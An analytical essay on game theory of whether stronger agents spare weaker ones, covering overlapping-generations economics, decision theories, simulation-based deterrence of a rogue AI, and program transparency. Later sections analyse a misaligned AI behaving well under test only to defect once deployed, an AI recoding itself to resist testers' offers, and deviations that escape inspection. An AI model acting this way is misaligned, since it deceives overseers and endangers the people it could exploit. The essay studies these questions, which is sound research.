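Exploitation by everyone is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium, for any value of p. If B expects C to exploit it regardless of what B does, B gets 3 by exploiting A and 2 by sparing A. The same is true for every other agent, so no agent gains by sparing when all the others exploit.

Removing the known end makes restraint possible but not inevitable. *Reputation and Repeated Games* argues that neither uncertain end dates nor infinite repetition satisfactorily resolves the chainstore paradox. It summarises the difficulty with the *folk theorem*, by which a very wide range of outcomes, including bad ones, can be equilibria if players care enough about a future with no known end.

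B's choice depends on its estimate of f, the fraction of possible successors that follow the rule. If a successor is certain to arrive, B exploits the weaker party when it thinks 40% would follow the rule, and spares it at 60%. If every agent shares the low estimate, they all exploit and the estimate looks right. A shared high estimate also looks right, because they all spare. Defenders of the chain argument expect agents to move to the better equilibrium because nearly all of them would gain from it, but an agent that still holds the low estimate will exploit.

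Agents would also struggle to solve this problem by learning, because each chooses once and can't change its conduct after seeing what its successor does. If C exploits a B that exploits, the record doesn't show whether C is following the rule or exploits everyone, but anyone who could read C's procedure would know.

### What economists learned from generations

Economists have studied almost the same problem with generations in place of civilisations. In Paul Samuelson's 1958 consumption-loan model, the young can give some of their income to the old, who have nothing to offer in return. The young can only hope that the next generation will support them in turn. Here the young are the stronger party, and the next generation is the successor. If giving support costs 1 and receiving it is worth 2, each generation faces the same payoffs as an agent in the chain.

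Hammond (1975) asked in the subtitle of *Charity* whether charity is altruism or cooperative egoism. Later economists trace much of the work on this subject to him. Shubik (1980), in *Intergenerational Political Economy*, described his model as one of "how to glue the generations together".

Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, argued that people with finite careers cooperate more if their organisation will outlast them. He found that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest jobs, because they have most of their careers ahead of them and so have more to lose if their colleagues stop cooperating. An agent in the chain is in a similar position before its successor arrives.

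The most general positive result is a folk theorem that Kandori (1992) proved in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*. If players live long enough and overlap for long enough, they can approximately sustain any outcome that benefits everyone, whatever game they are playing. The players who punish a defector may need a reward for it, and the reward might benefit the defector too. In Kandori's construction, the punishers therefore receive their reward only after the defector has died. The chain doesn't need this device, because punishing an exploiter is profitable in itself. But it also lacks the long overlaps that Kandori's theorem relies on, since each pair of agents meets once.

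Some ways of punishing are more plausible than others. Prescott and Ríos-Rull (2000) argue in *On the Equilibrium Concept for Overlapping Generations Organizations* that if beliefs are rational, any later generation in the first generation's situation must do as well as the first did. A rule under which everybody exploits forever after one offence fails this condition, because every later agent would end up with 3 when it could do better by ignoring the offence and starting the convention again. The good-standing rule avoids this problem because an agent that follows it can still expect at least 2 + 2p, whatever has happened before.

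### Successors with short memories

Kandori assumed that players know everything that happened before them. Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, found that with even mild limits on what people know about the past, no equilibrium without randomisation can sustain transfers between generations.

The same reasoning applies to the chain. Suppose each agent sees only what the agent directly below it did. D sees how C treated B, but not how B treated A, so D's treatment of C can't depend on what B did to A. C therefore has no reason to treat B differently depending on whether B exploited or spared A. And if C treats B the same either way, B has no reason to spare A.

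A longer memory doesn't help if it has a fixed limit. Suppose each agent sees the last two acts. D can see what B did, but E can't, so D gains nothing by taking B's conduct into account. D therefore considers only what C did, and every agent is in effect back to a memory of one act. The same steps reduce a memory of any fixed length to nothing. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013) give the general form of this argument in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*. If one agent responds to a past event, some later agent must respond to it too, and so on without end.

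Randomising seems to solve this problem. Suppose a successor is certain to arrive, and each agent always spares an agent that spared and spares an exploiter half the time. If C spares B, it gets 2 now and 2 when its successor spares it, for a total of 4. If C exploits B, it gets 3 now and an even chance of 2 later, which also averages 4. Since both choices give C the same expected payoff, it has no reason to depart from the rule, whatever B did. Everyone can therefore go on sparing, even if each agent remembers only one act.

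But C has no incentive to treat the two kinds of B differently. If C's payoff from exploiting varies slightly for private reasons, and is sometimes 3.01 and sometimes 2.99, C would exploit at 3.01 and spare at 2.99, whatever B did. B then has no reason to spare A. Economists often require an equilibrium to survive small disturbances like this, because no model gets everyone's payoffs exactly right. Bhaskar's randomised equilibria fail this test, which is due to John Harsanyi.

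Bhaskar and colleagues study games where agents move one at a time and all but at most one of them have short lives and short memories. They show that in any such game, once small private variations are added to the payoffs, the only equilibria that survive are those in which agents ignore past events that don't affect present payoffs. In their example, a shop faces a series of would-be competitors, each of whom sees only what happened to the previous one. With the variations added, every competitor enters and the shop never fights, even though the shop remembers everything and may be very patient.

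Yoon (2001) similarly finds that cooperation breaks down in certain overlapping-generations games if newcomers see only recent history. But the argument behind these results fails when several agents move at once, because each may respond to the past if it expects the others to. Two successors that arrive together might therefore hold B to account when one could not.

Earlier agents could also tell later ones what happened, but Bhaskar and colleagues warn that communication doesn't trivially solve the problem. In the chain, C would have good reason to tell D that B was guilty. Unlimited memory isn't entirely safe either, since strategies that depend on the distant past seem to fail when agents receive slightly different information about it.

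These theorems are about remembering events. Reading a decision procedure could make the most difference here, because D can examine C's procedure now without knowing anything about A or B. If D spares C only when C's procedure would spare deserving agents, then C has a definite reason to choose such a procedure. Small disturbances to C's payoffs won't change that choice, provided p is comfortably above 1/2. So a chain might sustain restraint if its members can read each other's procedures, even though it can't do so reliably when they see only a short record.

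### Would the strongest agents follow such a rule?

Defenders of the argument say it applies even to a powerful agent that sees nobody stronger, because the agent can't be sure that nobody stronger exists. *Why There Is Hope for an Alignment Solution* considers three possible stronger agents, which are advanced aliens, time travellers and the operators of a simulation. Aliens could have had time to develop, since the universe is 13.8 billion years old and Earth needed only about 4.5 billion years to produce a species that might build a superintelligence. The essay assumes a 50% chance that each of the three exists and calculates an 87.5% chance that at least one does, but this result is only as reliable as the assumed probabilities.

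Even a well-founded estimate of p wouldn't be enough, because B must also estimate how the successor would judge it. The successor might despise agents that waste resources on the weak. If such successors are as likely as ones that punish exploiters, and equally harsh, then q equals e and p drops out of the condition. The essay's reason for expecting a common standard is that Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player, won well-known tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But the players in those tournaments were equals who met many times. By the essay's own account, if one side can destroy the other with its first strike, the game is no longer repeated and defecting is rational.

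B has a better reason to expect restraint, which is that an agent unsure of being the strongest could benefit from a rule that protects the weak. There is no comparable argument for a rule that punishes kindness. This may make a successor more likely to follow the protective rule than the punishing one, but it is much weaker evidence than knowing that half of all successors follow the protective rule.

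The way agents become strong may reverse these odds. If exploiters collect 3 for every 2 that others collect, and this advantage compounds with each encounter, an exploiter will be almost 58 times as rich as a non-exploiter after ten encounters. An agent's successor would then most likely be one that ignored the rule. Defenders of the rule reply that agents who follow it can concentrate on growth first, keep the weak in small protected areas, and join forces against exploiters. If exploitation adds only 1% to an agent's resources each time, an exploiter will be about 10% ahead after ten encounters, and an alliance could easily make up the difference.

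Because the stronger party gives up so little to spare the weak this way, g is also lower, which makes deterrence easier. But leaving the weak only a small reserve may not be very merciful. A stronger party that counts this as sparing them has to accept that its own successor might leave it only a small reserve too.

Looking after some weak agents may still take more resources than they could ever return. The chain argument doesn't require them to return anything, since B's benefit comes from C, but it does require that B give up no more than p(q − e)L by sparing A. Sparing a very large or troublesome weaker party might exceed that limit, and the rule would then not protect it.

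The hardest objection for humans is that the rule might not protect them. Powerful agents could agree to spare everyone above a certain level of ability and do as they like with everyone below it. The table for the good-standing rule still applies, with everyone below that level treated as being in bad standing. So this version is also subgame-perfect when p is at least 1/2, whatever the level is. Everyone above it does at least as well as under a rule that covers everybody, because they can take 3 from those below and keep their good standing.

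Defenders reply that an agent that excludes humans from the rule's protection has to worry that a stronger agent will exclude it too. This worry is reasonable if nobody knows where stronger agents set the cutoff, and a rule with no cutoff is easier to agree on than a rule with one. But few people extend the rule to mosquitoes, so most human versions of it already have a cutoff.

Uncertainty about whom the rule covers gives humans some protection. Suppose B assigns probability h to its successor's rule covering humans. If every successor follows some version of the rule, B spares humans when phL is at least g. With a successor certain to arrive, h has to be at least 1/2 in the running example, but 1% is enough if B could lose 100 times what it would gain by exploiting humans.

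## Successors that may never appear: correlated choices and possible simulations

If a successor will one day read the stronger party, the stronger party has a reason for restraint even if it is a causal decision theorist, because it can still affect what the successor will find. Oesterheld illustrates this in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* with an agent that will play a cooperation game tomorrow against copies of itself made tonight. A causal decision theorist knows that the copies would otherwise all defect, because they won't be able to influence one another. It therefore binds itself today to cooperate, and every copy inherits the commitment.

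The decision theories disagree only if this preparation comes too late, or if nobody will ever read the stronger party's decision procedure. Suppose the successor copied the stronger party long ago and has already decided how to treat it. Nothing the stronger party does now can change that decision, so a CDT agent exploits the weaker party and collects the extra 1.

An EDT agent compares the payoff it expects given that it spares with the payoff it expects given that it exploits. In the running example, it spares if the successor is at least 50 percentage points less likely to exploit it given that it spares than given that it exploits.

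An FDT agent uses the same threshold but counts the correlation between its choice and how successors treat it only to the extent that it comes from a model of the agent's decision. Suppose successors dislike agents built by warlike species, and warlike species tend to build exploiters. An EDT agent may count sparing the weaker party as evidence that its builders weren't warlike. An FDT agent ignores that evidence, as in the smoking lesion problem, because its choice doesn't affect who built it.

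If the successor only might exist, the gap has to be wider. If the stronger party knows that nobody stronger exists or ever will, then under all three theories, it should exploit the weaker party, as long as it reasons only from what it now knows. An updateless agent may still spare the weaker party, because it follows the policy it would have chosen before it knew this. In the table, any successor follows the good-standing rule and is likely enough to exist that it affects the choice.

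| Agent | A successor will read it | A successor read it long ago | No successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Spares, if it can still prepare | Exploits | Exploits |
| Evidential | Spares | Spares, if its choice is strong enough evidence | Exploits |
| Functional | Spares | Spares, if the successor modelled its decision well enough | Exploits |
| Updateless | Spares | Depends on what it would have chosen beforehand | May spare |

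### Learning that one is the strongest

The standard argument for updatelessness uses a bet called *counterfactual mugging*. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, resolving to pay has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100). After the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100. An updateless agent pays anyway. Oesterheld thinks it should, because it would have committed itself to paying if it had thought about the matter in time.

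An agent that discovers it is the strongest is like an agent that has seen tails. Before the discovery, it thought a successor would arrive with probability p. Suppose a successor would read its whole policy and exploit it for any clause that permits exploiting the innocent. The agent could have chosen among three policies:

| Policy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Always spare | 2 + 2p |
| Spare, unless nobody is stronger | 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p |
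| Always exploit | 3 |

If p was above 1/2, the first policy was best. An updateless agent still follows it after learning its rank, so it accepts 2 when it could safely take 3. The other kinds of agent recalculate with p = 0 and exploit.

But updatelessness isn't enough by itself. The result also depends on the successor objecting to an exception that lets the agent exploit when it is strongest, even if the agent never used it. A successor that arrives can see that the agent was not the strongest and that it spared the weaker party. If that satisfies the successor, the second policy is worth 4p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + p, which beats always sparing whenever p is below 1. An updateless agent would then include the exception in its policy and exploit if it found that it was strongest.

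*The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), a short story by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, gives a successor a reason to care about the exception. A newly built superintelligence wakes in a universe 12.8 billion years old. It reasons that an older superintelligence almost certainly exists and will crush it, so it simulates this older brother to negotiate a surrender. The older brother really is the oldest, but it is frightened too, because when it woke it had the same evidence and drew the same conclusion. The two agree that whichever is stronger will protect the other's values, or at least leave it a star system of its own.

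The older brother then makes a second demand. In some worlds the younger one comes first and finds the species that would have built the older one. The exception for the strongest might let the younger one destroy that species before it builds the older brother. So the older brother commits that, if it exists, it will destroy any superintelligence that would not have spared that species in a world where the older brother didn't exist.

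The younger superintelligence objects that by the time the older one can carry out the threat, it will have no reason to. The older one answers that it will act as though its choices could determine whether it ever existed. A commenter on the story finds this absurd because any superintelligence considering the bargain already exists, so it can ignore worlds in which it doesn't. The commenter argues that it would do better to make peace with the superintelligences it meets and conquer every species that hasn't built one yet. Punishing a conqueror might also mean fighting an opponent that has gained resources through conquest.

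The objection is right about an agent that reasons from its present knowledge, and the story is persuasive mostly because it assumes that superintelligences don't reason this way. Sparing young species is also riskier here than in the running example, because they may later build competitors.

Another commenter questions even the first bargain, because an agent whose satisfaction rises in proportion to its resources would rather have a 50.001% chance of the whole universe than half of it for certain. This problem doesn't arise in the running example because exploitation wastes something. An agent equally likely to be strong or weak averages 2 if the strong spare the weak and 1.5 if they exploit them. If exploiters wasted nothing and took all 4, the average would be 2 either way, and an agent that thought itself even slightly more likely to be the strong one would refuse the deal.

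### Choices that go together

In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave another argument for restraint when no one reads the agent's decision procedure. He sent the same letter to friends and colleagues, asking each to answer C or D without talking to the others. In the simplified version Oesterheld uses, there are 20 players. A player who answers C gives each of the other 19 players $2, and one who answers D gets $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone answers C and $5 if everyone answers D. But any one player gets $5 more by answering D, whatever the others do.

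The letter adds that the players were all chosen because they think alike about such problems, so each can expect that the others will probably reach the same answer. Hofstadter called cooperation for this reason *superrationality*. It doesn't require near-certainty. If answering C makes each of the other 19 players about 13 percentage points more likely to answer C, the expected gain is 19 × $2 × 0.13, or about $5, which is what answering C costs.

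The argument for cooperating fails if players learn too much about each other's choices. Suppose a player takes a postcard marked C to the post office, and a postal worker with an almost perfect record of predicting such games says that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. The player's own choice is now hardly any further evidence of what the others will do, so an EDT agent switches to D. Since the postal worker tells everyone something similar, nearly everyone defects, and they are all worse off for having heard the prediction. Only players who had resolved to ignore such news, or who act as if they had, still cooperate.

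The stronger party faces the same difficulty. While it does not know what its successor will do, its own choice can be evidence about the successor's. Once it learns what the successor has decided, or that there is no successor, it no longer has an evidential reason to spare the weaker party.

### Cooperating with agents too far away to meet

Oesterheld thinks Hofstadter's argument seldom applies on Earth, because people usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. He applies it instead to agents too far apart to ever exchange signals. In a large enough universe, some of them think about such problems in the same way. If one of these agents promotes the others' values when it gives up little by doing so, it has evidence that they do the same for its own.

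Even weak correlations can matter, because there may be so many agents. If one agent's cooperation makes each of a billion distant agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate, it can expect 10 million more cooperators. The stronger party can have a reason to help a weaker one that will never be able to help it in return, because its choice is correlated with the choices of still stronger agents deciding how to treat agents like it.

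This would give the weak some protection even from a stronger party that expects no successor, but only if the stronger party cares about what happens in places it will never see. An agent that wants only to keep its own planet gains nothing if 10 million distant agents become kinder. Oesterheld argues that this benefit comes only from helping other superrational cooperators, which may leave out animals, small children and anyone who rejects the argument.

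Most causal decision theorists think reasoning from correlated choices is nonsense. An agent that follows causal decision theory can't get the same result by preparing in advance, because it can bind copies made of it later but not distant agents that already exist and never descended from it.

### Does the strong agent's choice resemble the stronger one's?

A single successor is much harder to influence this way than a billion distant agents. In the running example, the stronger party's choice to spare the weaker one would have to make the successor at least 50 percentage points more likely to spare the stronger party. That is plausible if the successor is a near-copy, but it would more likely be far more capable and built by somebody else for different purposes.

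Oesterheld doubts that only near-copies make correlated choices. A decision theory can suit minds with all kinds of values and ways of forming beliefs, so agents with little else in common might reason the same way about cooperation. He concedes that nobody has a settled theory of how such choices correlate. He adds that an act done for one reason gives no evidence about agents that lack that reason. If the stronger party spares the weaker one because it fears a successor, it learns little from that choice about how a successor that fears nobody will behave.

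The choices could in principle be negatively correlated, so that sparing makes the successor more likely to exploit. Oesterheld shows that among n agents who each either cooperate or defect, the average covariance between pairs can't fall below −1/(4(n − 1)) but can be as high as 1/4. With a billion agents, the lower limit is therefore close to zero. With two, it is −1/4, so the result doesn't rule out a strong negative correlation with a single successor. He also thinks few minds would be built to invert the conclusions of minds like their own.

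Being the strongest might give an agent a reason to defect that others don't share. Oesterheld imagines a player named Dennis who favours the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The rule fails because every player has an equally good reason to exempt himself, and if Dennis does so, the others probably will too. But if an agent exempts itself because it is the strongest, no weaker agent can use the same reason. The strongest agents in other regions can, but they will never meet this agent, so they can't exploit it. Their choices matter to it only if it cares about somebody they might exploit, such as weak agents elsewhere that share its values.

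More powerful agents therefore tend to be less interested in cooperating. A powerless agent would gladly join any arrangement that spares it, while an all-powerful agent that knows its position has little reason to join. Agents in between are less sure of their rank, and some agents may punish exploiters out of pride, even when doing so harms them. But there is no reason to expect these effects to offset the advantage of being strong. If cooperation emerges, its terms will probably favor powerful agents.

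Some people hope that distant civilisations will settle on shared norms instead of striking individual bargains. They wouldn't have to simulate each other, since self-verifying arguments, like the proofs behind FairBot, need much less computing power. A norm against entering another civilisation's territory without its consent might have wide appeal, because it is simple and nearly every agent has a boundary to protect. Even people who expect such norms doubt that an AI would automatically discover and obey them. Such norms would also need a rule for whose consent counts, which brings back the problem of a cutoff below which the strong may do as they like.

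### The possibility of being inside a test

A stronger party might search its whole universe, find nobody stronger, and still be wrong about its position, because its universe could be a test that someone else is running. In that case, the tester is a successor that already exists and is watching the stronger party to decide what to do with it. Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a speculation about God for April Fools' Day, lists "simulation capture" and trade between agents that never meet as ideas its argument depends on.

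An agent doesn't need an unusual decision theory to care that it might be in a test, since its actions might cause the tester to reward or punish it. Oesterheld notes that even an agent that follows causal decision theory may take one box in Newcomb's problem if it thinks it might be the predictor's simulation and cares about what the real agent wins.

Let s be the stronger party's credence that it is in a test, R what it loses if a tester catches it exploiting, and G what it gains by exploiting if the situation is real. Assume that exploiting a simulated victim is worth nothing. Compared with sparing, exploiting then loses R with probability s and gains G with probability 1 − s. Restraint pays if

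sR ≥ (1 − s)G.

Dividing through gives s ≥ G/(G + R). In the running example, G is 1 and R is 2 if the tester punishes as a successor would, so s must be at least 1/3. The threshold for the probability of a real successor was higher, at 1/2, because an agent punished by a real successor still keeps what it took.

The threshold can be far lower if the weak need very little. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with collectors. If it left a gap for Earth's sunlight, it would give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy it could collect. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault wouldn't necessarily pay just because the amount is small, and an AI that doesn't care about anything on Earth would have no reason to leave the gap.

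Suppose the AI thinks testers would give it a prize worth a millionth of the Sun's output for leaving the gap. In units of the Sun's output, G is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and R is 10⁻⁶, so restraint is worthwhile if s is at least about 0.00045, or one chance in 2,200. If s or R is zero, restraint isn't worthwhile however small G is, which is Yudkowsky's point about Arnault.

### From a threat to a prize

In 2007, Rolf Nelson suggested on a mailing list that people could use this kind of doubt to deter a rogue AI. In his example, the AI wants only to complete a long calculation and is about to turn the Earth into computers for it. People who succeed in building a friendly AI could have it simulate such rogue AIs, and any simulation in which the AI harmed anyone would be shut down. A real rogue AI would then wonder whether it was in one of these simulations.

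The philosopher Adam Elga had already considered a human version. Dr Evil learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga argues that since Dr Evil can't tell which of the two he is, he should consider both equally likely, so s is 1/2. With nine duplicates, s would be 9/10. *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), a blog post, reports that Elga concluded Dr Evil should give in, but was "not entirely comfortable" with that conclusion.

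The same blog lists six ways the plan could fail with an AI. The AI might destroy the world before it considers whether it is in a simulation, or wrongly reason that it is not. Its makers might program it to believe that its world is real, or it might evolve to act on that assumption. It might use EDT and create many simulated copies of itself. It might care only about things outside any simulation, or refuse on principle to let anyone manipulate it. The blog describes the chance of success as small but not negligible, and the plan as perhaps worth trying given the stakes.

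Nick Bostrom later used the term *anthropic capture* for the idea that an AI might serve imagined simulators because it takes seriously the chance that they control it. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) addresses the AI directly and gives it what he calls instrumental reasons not to exterminate humanity.

A 2024 version offers a prize instead of a threat. If humans someday build an AI that shares their aims and settle much of the universe, they run convincing simulations of young AIs taking over worlds like ours. An AI passes if it leaves its humans free and unharmed and changes its own code so that it will protect them for at least a billion years. It must do this before it is smart enough to tell whether it is in a simulation. An AI that passes gets ten real planets, and one that fails gets at most a computer to run on. If the AI gives up one planet by sparing the Earth, G is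 1 and R is about 10, so s must be at least 1/11.

A prize also works for an AI that doesn't value simulated outcomes. An AI that wants a calculation done may be content to have it done in a simulation, but one that wants paperclips may not value simulated ones. The prize would let it make paperclips on a real planet after the test.

The timing requirement matters because the AI will later gather better evidence about whether it is in a simulation. As the world it controls grows, it becomes less likely that anyone would simulate all of it, so s falls. An AI that has only decided to spare humans might then change its mind, so the tester rewards only an AI that has made itself unable to reverse that decision.

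### Who pays

The prizes have to come from somewhere. Let f be the fraction of worlds like ours in which humans succeed, and let each of those worlds run N tests with a prize of R. In the remaining worlds, a rogue AI faces the real choice. For every real rogue AI there are then fN/(1 − f) simulated ones. If an AI can't tell which it is, it takes this ratio as its odds of being in a test, and the earlier condition becomes

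NR ≥ G(1 − f)/f.

The left side is the total value of the prizes in each successful world, so a few large prizes deter as well as many small ones with the same total. If f is 1% and sparing the Earth means giving up one planet, each successful world has to set aside 99 planets.

The formula also implies that the successful worlds hand over at least as many planets as they save, since across all worlds they give up fNR and the AIs elsewhere give up (1 − f)G. People in the successful worlds would agree to this only if they value a planet with people on it much more than an extra empty one. Someone who thinks value grows in proportion to resources, wherever they are, would probably refuse. But a few sympathetic people with enough resources could supply all the planets the scheme needs, so it doesn't require everyone to share their values.

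The harder problem is that f might be tiny. Sceptics suggest that humanity's success or failure may already be nearly settled. If success required 75 more coin tosses to land the right way, f would be about one in 38 sextillion, and saving one planet would mean giving up 38 sextillion planets. Defenders reply that the relevant worlds could have diverged from ours 200 years ago, or could simply contain a species similar enough to ours to think of the same plan. The AI only has to believe that such species sometimes succeed.

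Sparing the Earth could also mean giving up more than one planet, because the AI might want to turn the Earth into a factory so that it can set off for other galaxies sooner. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach. Those galaxies contain a vast number of planets, but they are only about one part in five billion of everything the AI could reach. If f is 1%, successful worlds could compensate it for a year's delay with about one part in 50 million of their resources. The plan gives much less protection during the takeover itself, when an AI in a race with rivals might lose everything by delaying.

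### Testers who want something else

All this assumes that a tester would want the weak spared. Suppose the stronger party also gives credence s₂ to a tester that would reward exploitation with R₂, and write s₁ and R₁ for the kind that rewards sparing. Restraint then pays only if

s₁R₁ ≥ s₂R₂ + (1 − s₁ − s₂)G.

If the two kinds of tester are equally likely and equally generous, their effects cancel out, and the agent exploits for the sake of G. Defenders of the plan think friendly testers are more likely, because the descendants of a species like ours have an unusually good reason to simulate this moment in its history. Someone who thinks simulators could have any of countless purposes will find this less convincing.

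An AI that cares mainly about survival could compete with human testers by running its own simulations. It might take over the universe, simulate its younger self many times, and let every copy live. A young AI that expects this may consider it safe to exploit humans even if it is probably in a simulation. It isn't clear whether such an AI would prefer this strategy to sparing humans, though sparing them would still take few resources and would protect it if a human tester is watching.

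Another defence is for the AI to change its own code, before it looks at the outside world, so that it can no longer understand such offers. If the testers notice that they can't influence it, they may decide not to run the tests. But if they run them anyway, the AI loses the prize in every test. Like the commitments discussed earlier, this defence works only if the testers respond to it, because ignoring the possibility doesn't make s any smaller.

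### Tests the agent can't remember

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study a tester who can't threaten an AI or offer it prizes. This tester, the principal, wants to put the AI to work but doesn't know whether it shares the principal's aims. A misaligned AI wants to do the job badly, but it gets nothing unless the principal deploys it. If it recognised a test, it would behave well until deployment, and the test wouldn't reveal the misalignment. The principal therefore runs N identical tests, erases the AI's memory after each one, and makes the real task look the same. The AI knows the procedure but can't tell which test it is in, or whether it is doing the real task.

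Suppose deployment is worth r to a misaligned AI if it does the job badly and −1 if it does the job well, and the principal deploys only an AI that does well in every test. If the AI always behaves well, it will be deployed but will also behave well on the real task, and end up with −1. If it always behaves badly, it will never be deployed. So it randomises, doing well each time with some probability x. Its expected payoff is xᴺ(r(1 − x) − x), which is highest when

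x = N/(N + 1) × r/(r + 1).

Suppose r = 4 and a cautious principal gains 0.2 from a good job and loses 1 from a bad one. Adding tests then makes the AI behave better in each one but less likely to pass them all and reach deployment. With one test, it does well, and so reaches deployment, 40% of the time. With nine, it does well in each test 72% of the time but passes all nine only about 5% of the time. With 19, it does well in each test 76% of the time and passes them all about once in 180 attempts.

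Uncertainty therefore helps the principal by exposing misaligned AIs, which Chen and colleagues call *screening*, and by making any that get through behave better, which they call *disciplining*. But the AI behaves well at most r/(r + 1) of the time, here 80%, because deployment wouldn't be worth it to the AI if it had to behave well more often.

If the principal values a good job more highly, it may prefer to deploy even misaligned AIs and rely on disciplining them. It can then ask for good behaviour in slightly less than r/(r + 1) of the tests. The AI complies, and with enough tests the principal does better than if it could identify and reject every misaligned AI.

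This part of the result requires commitment. If the principal always found a misaligned AI worth deploying, it would ignore the test results, and the AI would then have no reason to behave well. Without commitment, the principal can still screen effectively, but it can do no better than if it deployed only aligned AIs. If the principal can commit, screening works even when the AI gets some clues about whether it faces a test or the real task, as long as no clue proves that the task is real.

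Chen and colleagues also consider an AI that remembers everything but doesn't know how many tests there will be. With commitment, a random number of tests works as well as erasing the AI's memory. Without commitment, the tests leave the principal no better off than relying on its original opinion of the AI, for the same reason that a chain of successors breaks down if everyone knows where it ends. In the last period in which the principal might deploy it, a misaligned AI knows that the task is real and does it badly. The principal foresees this, and an AI that has behaved well up to then looks no more trustworthy than it did at the start.

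The running example is more favorable to the tester in one respect. In the model, a misaligned AI would rather stay unused than do a good job, whereas in the running example the stronger party gets 2 even when it spares. Chen and colleagues show that if the AI prefers doing a good job to not being deployed, the principal can make it behave well all the time.

But the principal in the model has power because it can withhold deployment, and nobody can do that to a stronger party already in control. People could use such tests before an AI becomes the stronger party. Afterwards, only someone even stronger could withhold anything from it, and the AI would have to believe that such a tester might exist.

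## What has to be visible, and how reliably

A successor can hold exploitation against the stronger party only if it can tell that exploitation happened. It might look at the stronger party's record, test its behavior, check how closely it resembles the successor, or read its whole decision procedure. The stronger party can fake some of these more easily than others.

A successor with a complete record is hard to fool, because any exploitation of the weaker party adds to the record. Real records have gaps, though, and in the running example a successor that misses more than half of all exploitation can't deter the stronger party. A record also does little to help a successor decide whether to trust the stronger party with something new.

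### Deviations that leave no trace

Duclaux and colleagues prove a theorem about when inspection makes no difference. In their model, two players submit programs, and each program receives an observation of the other before it acts, which might be the other's full code, a rough idea of what kind of program it is, or nothing. A player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always swap its program for another that looks the same to the other player but takes whichever action the player wants. The theorem states that if both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which neither player randomises have the same outcomes as those of the original game.

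For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the proof is short. If player 1's program cooperated in equilibrium, player 1 could replace it with one that defects but looks the same to player 2's program. Player 2's program would act as before and player 1 would get 1 more, so the original pair of programs could not have been an equilibrium. The same argument applies to player 2, so both must defect in any equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, as it is when programs can read each other in full.

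In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is ruled out if even one player can deviate undetectably. Suppose only the stronger party can. By the same argument, its program defects in any equilibrium. The weaker party's program then defects too, even though all of the weaker party's deviations are detectable. If it cooperated, the weaker party would get 0, and it could get at least 1 by submitting a program that always defects.

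A player has undetectable deviations only if every group of programs that the other player can't tell apart contains at least one program for each action. With eight programs and two actions, each group must have at least two programs, so the other player can receive at most four different observations. A player that reads the full code can tell all the programs apart, so its opponent has no undetectable deviations.

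The theorem concerns two players who act at the same time, but the same reasoning applies to a successor. If the stronger party can exploit the weaker one and look exactly like an agent that spared it, the successor must treat both cases alike. The stronger party then gains 1 by exploiting, however strict the successor's rule is.

A tester learns how a program behaves only on the inputs tried, and the program can do anything on other inputs without the tester noticing. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests deter opportunism only if a program can't distinguish real inputs from test inputs. If a stronger party can tell simulated victims from real ones, it might spare a thousand simulated victims and exploit the first real one, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

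### How much transparency cooperation needs

There are many degrees of visibility between full code and no information. Duclaux and colleagues explored them with the eight programs whose populations they had simulated. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If one exploits the other, the exploiter gets 3 and the victim gets −1.

When the programs can read each other completely, every equilibrium is a mixture of one or more of 21 extreme equilibria, which fall into three connected components. In 16 of the 21, both players' programs always cooperate, and in four they always defect. In the remaining one, each player submits CooperateBot half the time and otherwise picks one of two programs that simulate how their opponent would treat simpler programs. Both sides then cooperate with probability 11/18, and each gets an average payoff of 1.5.

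In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will. A player can submit CooperateBot at most two thirds of the time, because DefectBot gets 3 from it and would otherwise average more than the 2 that each player gets from mutual cooperation. Most of the remainder can be TitForTatBot, which treats its opponent as that opponent would treat CooperateBot. But some must be DupocBot, because TitForTatBot can be exploited by OBot, which cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. A 1/9 share of DupocBot is enough to protect the other programs. Against a mixture of 2/3 CooperateBot, 2/9 TitForTatBot and 1/9 DupocBot, DefectBot and OBot both average exactly 2. With any less DupocBot, one of them would average more.

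In the second part of the experiment, each program receives only a belief about its opponent, in the form of a probability for each of the eight programs. Transparency, measured from 0 to 1, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. Each program also has a level of caution. It cooperates only if it assigns at least that much probability to opponents it would cooperate with if it knew their identity. Duclaux and colleagues tried behavioural information, which leaves programs that act alike hard to tell apart, and syntactic information, which leaves programs with similar code hard to tell apart.

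At each level of caution, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium at some level of transparency and remains one at every higher level:

| Caution | Transparency needed, behavioural | Transparency needed, syntactic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency rises. With behavioural information and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reached it. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium above the threshold, but no population settled there.

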